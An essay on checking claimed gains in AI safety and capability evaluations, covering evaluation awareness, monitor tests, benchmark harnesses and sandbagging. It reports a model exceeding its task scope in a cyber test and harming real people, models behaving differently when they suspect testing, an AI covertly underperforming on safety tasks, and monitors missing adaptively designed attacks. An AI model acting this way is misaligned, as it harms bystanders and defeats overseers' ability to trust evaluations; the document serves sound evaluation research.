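Suppose test awareness alone explains the improvement, so that Mythos 5.2 would still break out in 39% of scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test and never does when it suspects one. For the overall rate to fall to 3.1%, it would have to suspect a test in 1 − 3.1/39, or about 92%, of scenarios.

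One published figure is high enough for that, but another is far too low. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But a model can consider this without changing its behavior. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators read the model's internal states and judged that awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. If suspicion restrained the model in only 43% of the sandbox scenarios, the rate would have fallen to no lower than about 22%, and something else must explain the rest of the drop.

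The three figures come from different tests, so combining them can't settle the matter, but it does show that we need to know how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, and in which direction. As cheema points out, Anthropic has published little or nothing on this.

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better if it believes its conduct is being graded, or worse if it thinks the people involved aren't real. In a UK AISI test of cyber capability in July 2026, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people involved were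 simulated.

Reasoning that a scenario is simulated is a poor excuse for harmful behaviour, though, because Mythos 5 also often acted harmfully in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would hurt real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Bad behaviour in a test counts against a model whatever it believed, while good behaviour is reassuring only if the model's awareness of being tested did not produce it.

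The most direct way to separate the explanations is to change the model's awareness of being evaluated while keeping the scenario the same. Researchers can do this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the internal activity that represents a concept. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. These results come from earlier models, so they show that awareness can create a false improvement, but not that it did so for Mythos 5.2.

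Suppose that suppressing awareness raised Mythos 5.2's rate from 3% to 12% but left Mythos 5's at 39%. Then 27 of the 36 points of improvement would be real, and awareness would account for the other 9. Researchers need to suppress awareness in both models, because it may have lowered or raised Mythos 5's rate too. They also need a control in which they steer an unrelated concept just as strongly, since any interference with a model's internals can make it behave erratically.

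Sorting transcripts by whether the model mentions a test is much easier, but unreliable. According to IAPS, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. If both figures applied to the same transcripts, the model would have recognized the test in about four-fifths of the transcripts labeled "unaware". Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%), so counting disclosures would have wrongly suggested that awareness fell from one model to the next.

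Outsiders can build realistic scenarios, but they usually can't steer a developer's model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that external evaluators need access to model internals for this reason. Until somebody publishes steering results for Mythos 5.2, the drop from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence about its behaviour in tests but weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether training or awareness explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5.

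### Defences tested against weak attacks

Developers also protect models with defences such as filters and monitors, and measure how many attacks get through. The result depends on whether the attackers take the defence into account. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 known attacks succeed against an unprotected model, and 2 succeed after the developers add a filter. Testers then study the filter and design 100 new attacks, of which 40 succeed. The filter helps, but the fall from 60% to 2% greatly overstates how much, because the known attacks were designed before the filter existed.

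This mistake has a long history in research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recently published defences. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hindered standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Attacks designed for those seven defences defeated six completely and one partly.

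They also listed warning signs that a robustness test is faulty. One works like a control run, in which the attacker may change an image without any limit. Every attack should then succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a different one. If a defence still appears to hold, the test is probably failing to measure its robustness.

Current systems have the same problem. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that a single monitor for AI agents missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A developer could therefore report a hundredfold improvement by changing only the test attacks. Anyone claiming robustness needs to state who designed the attacks, what they knew about the defence and how long they had to adapt to it.

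### What to report beside a safety gain

Evaluations should report the valid-response rate alongside every harm rate, for both the old and new versions. In the opening example, valid-response rates of 100% and 40% would have made the fault obvious.

Over-refusal should be reported separately, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful reply. A score that combines over-refusal with harmful compliance can hide which of them changed. The refusal benchmark in Gringras's study has 375 harmless requests and 125 unsafe ones, so the combined score gives harmless requests three times as much weight, and a model that answers everything scores 75%. The six models averaged 74.5% when answering directly. Map-reduce raised the average by 8.4 points, an apparent safety gain, but Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

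Capability can fall while a safety score rises. With the critic scaffold, the models' accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ questions whose right answer is "unknown", but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose text contains the answer. A team that reported only the first result would show a small improvement in bias without revealing that the models too often claim not to know.

A second judge can catch the first judge's mistakes, unless it makes the same ones. On the refusal benchmark, Opus 4.6 agreed with Gringras's main judge on 94.7% of the grades compared (kappa 0.86). GPT-5.2 agreed much less (kappa 0.49), though that comparison covered only about 50 replies. The study had no blind human grading to show which judge was right.

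Human labels are most useful on replies that the grader has passed. Suppose an old and a new model each give 200 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts. The grader catches 180 from the old model but only 80 from the new one, which words its harmful replies more politely. The reported rate falls from 18% to 8%. If people then label 100 randomly chosen passed replies from each model, they should find about 2 harmful ones from the old model and 13 from the new.

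## How to test a capability claim before relying on it

Some very large gains hold up under every check. Two of the largest in 2026 were on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath. The organization that runs each test provided the main evidence, but each headline comparison still exaggerated or blurred what had changed.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

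OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which puzzled the company because the model had already beaten a full-length Pokémon game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traced much of the problem to the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

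ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the adapted one lets a model use its provider's memory features. The table shows scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not reported |
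| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100%, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the foundation's 70.3% in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% combines the effects of a better model and a better harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. On the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol. The gap was probably larger on the adapted harness. If the new settings had added 25 points to Sol's score on the unpublished games, as they did on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 33%, or 67 points less than Astra. So the model accounts for most of the jump on either harness.

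Several things make a fault unlikely. ARC Prize ran the tests itself and published the score and cost at all six reasoning levels. With the adapted harness, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so picking the best level could have added only about 3 points. (With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a score there means little unless the level is stated.) ARC Prize also examined Astra's replays and found notes in which the model had written each game's rules in shorthand.

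Other developers soon had similar results. ARC Prize lists 99.09% for a Gemini 4 model and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't say which harness it used. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% and that the winning programs are open source and run offline, so anyone can test them.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by mathematicians. The test changed between its launch in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%, and September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the later score to 98%.

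Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, once estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 5% of problems contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The final figure, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, was 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. According to Digital Applied (2026), scores then rose across the board while the rankings stayed much the same, as one would expect if correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the old answer key.

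The revision can't explain most of the jump. Of the 43 remaining problems, two are public and 41 are private, so a score of 97.6% means 40 of the 41 private problems were solved. The launch score of about 5% was two or three problems out of 48. Even if that model had also solved all 12 corrected problems without getting credit, it would have solved at most 15 of today's 41, or 37%, which is still at least 60 points below the new score.

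A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has seen part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier comparison of models, says that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. The revision removed at most seven of those 20. If the split is otherwise unchanged, at least 13 held-back problems remain, and Astra solved at least 12 of them, since it missed only one problem in all. Digital Applied also puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at roughly 88% on the revised Tier 4 in June. Access to the problems may have helped OpenAI a little, but it isn't needed to explain scores this high.

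### Results that can be checked directly

A score is only as good as the pipeline behind it. Some results need no pipeline, because anyone can check the answer itself.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the map *F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a table of partial derivatives whose determinant is 1 at every point, and another polynomial map, (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes it. The conjecture said that over the complex numbers, whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

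A reader can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by multiplying out the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then plugging in two different points that the map sends to the same place. A map that sends two points to the same place has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the example. If the check passes, the counterexample is valid whether or not the model had a fair harness, and regardless of how many attempts failed first.

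Long proofs are harder to check by reading. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Roughly, this means no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Both companies released versions written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows from Lean's axioms and any others declared in the proof.

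Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Someone who wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes might write "for every *n* there is a prime *p*" and forget to add that *p* must exceed *n*. Lean would accept a proof that used 2 for every *n*, which wouldn't show that there are infinitely many primes. For VP ≠ VNP, a reader has to check the definition of a computation. If it forbade reusing an intermediate result, the theorem would be true but weaker. The reader also has to check that the proof adds no axiom that makes the theorem easier to prove. These checks take far less work than reading the whole proof, because only the statement and its definitions need human judgement.

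The same care applies to benchmarks that use Lean. Epoch AI built one from 68 mathematical conjectures. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of the formal statements, and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch warns that these may contain errors because its staff are not Lean experts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another collection of open problems, limited to those whose solutions a computer can verify.

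An unsolved problem has no answer key to leak, which removes the most common source of false gains. One verified solution shows that a system can solve that problem, but it doesn't show how often the system solves similar problems or how much help it had.

### When a result looks too poor

OpenAI looked into its ARC-AGI-3 score because it was embarrassingly low. Fewer people have a motive to question a low score on a safety-related skill, particularly if it fits what they already believe about AI.

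*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge AI safety research. A model reads two research proposals and picks the better one, and its score is the share of 92 pairs on which it agrees with experienced researchers. Other researchers would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

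With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is 5.2 points, so any score between about 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing. Even Fable 5's 60% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Baig and his co-authors tested about 20 models, and the best score among 20 independent guessers would also average about 60%. A test would need about 190 pairs to detect a true accuracy of 60% four times out of five.

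If a score really is below chance, something must be pushing the model towards the wrong answers.

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Bad luck on 92 pairs | Collect more pairs |
| The scoring code reads answers backwards | Submit the official labels as answers, which must score 100% |
| The model favours whichever proposal comes first | Show every pair in both orders |
| The harness cuts off or discards the model's reasoning | Rerun Fable 5 beside the new models, then give all of them more room to think |
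| The labels are wrong | Have new researchers judge the disputed pairs without seeing the labels |
| The model uses a different standard from the researchers | Score different kinds of pair separately |
| The model is underperforming on purpose | Try equally hard pairs from a field unrelated to safety |
| The model lacks the skill, and chance took it below 50% | Repeat on new pairs, where the score should return to about 50% |

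Some evidence points to a different standard. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, and random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

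Deliberate underperformance is also worth testing for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence of it in an earlier version of the model that scored below chance, but this evidence doesn't show that it happened on TASTE.

An audit of a poor result sometimes finds no bug in the pipeline. In the project where a harness had recorded failed scripts as successes, Gilda and Gilda also noticed that scores never rose above 90.5% of the best known result. They suspected another bug, but the limit was real and came from a component that the language model chose every time.

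### A procedure

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, and an early one often settles the matter.

1. State the claim and the setup exactly. "Astra scores 99.9%" leaves out the harness, the reasoning level and the set of games. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is for the public games, so it belongs beside 13.3% and not 7.8%. Gilda and Gilda would also attach an expiry date to each score, since test questions leak into training data over time.

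2. Publish the raw outputs. If secrecy prevents this, CAISI suggests sharing them for a representative subset of tasks, or at least describing the configuration and how reviewers looked for cheating. CAISI learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they ran it without.

3. Rerun the baseline on the same harness. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) did this for attacks on a simulated company network, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

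4. Have outsiders rerun it. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that with the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

5. Use fresh tasks, or tasks about events still to come, and make some of them resemble the intended use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them top its general index of AI capabilities.

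6. Report how many attempts were made. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in one run (13%), but Epoch AI counted eight (17%) across two. The effect can be much larger. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20.

The third step requires deciding what counts as a fair common harness. Leech and colleagues observe that the same prompt can suit one model better than another, but that letting each team choose its own prompt allows it to pick the one that makes its model look best. ARC Prize handles this well by reporting results in two columns, one comparing models under equal conditions and the other showing what each can do with its provider's tools.

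### How much checking is enough

The depth of checking should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let *P* be the chance that the result is false, *c* the share of false results a check catches, and *f* the share of true results it wrongly rejects. If relying on a false result would lose *L*, and rejecting a true one would lose *G*, a check that costs *C* is worth running when

$$P\,c\,L > C + (1-P)\,f\,G$$

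Suppose the chance of a fault is 34%, as in the more favourable of the opening examples, and a check catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound results. The condition becomes 0.27*L* > *C* + 0.03*G*. If a rerun costs €5,000, a blogger who would lose perhaps €500 worth of reputation should skip it, state the setup and link to the outputs. A company about to spend €1 million moving to a new model should pay for the rerun, even if wrongly rejecting the model would also cost €1 million.

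A decision to release a model justifies all six steps, whether the result is impressive or reassuring. If a broken tool makes a dangerous model look harmless, *L* includes harm to people who had no part in the decision.

### Objections

Checking a capability claim is expensive. The 12 scores that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000 to produce, and few academic groups could repeat that. The first two steps cost very little, however, and rerunning a random tenth of the tasks is often enough to show that a claimed 50-point gain isn't real, though it can't settle whether a two-point gain is.

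Access is a harder problem because money alone doesn't solve it. When Google's Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, outsiders could not test that model. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes manually testing a publicly available variation of it through an app. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that enthusiasts got an early look at the model and sceptics did not. Laboratories have partly addressed this problem. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version without biological safeguards, and AISI tested with cyber safeguards off. But the company still chooses who gets access, and SecureBio delivered its final report only four days before the release.

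The last objection is that people who get used to finding faults stop believing true results. Anyone who dismissed every jump on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 would have been badly wrong by September. The best protection is to say beforehand what evidence would be convincing, and then to accept that evidence if it appears. ARC Prize had predicted that models would continue to need more actions than people even when they solved a game. When Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, ARC Prize published the result and said its prediction had been wrong. Neither ARC Prize nor Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, regards the score as proof of general intelligence, though Marcus thought the advance looked genuine.
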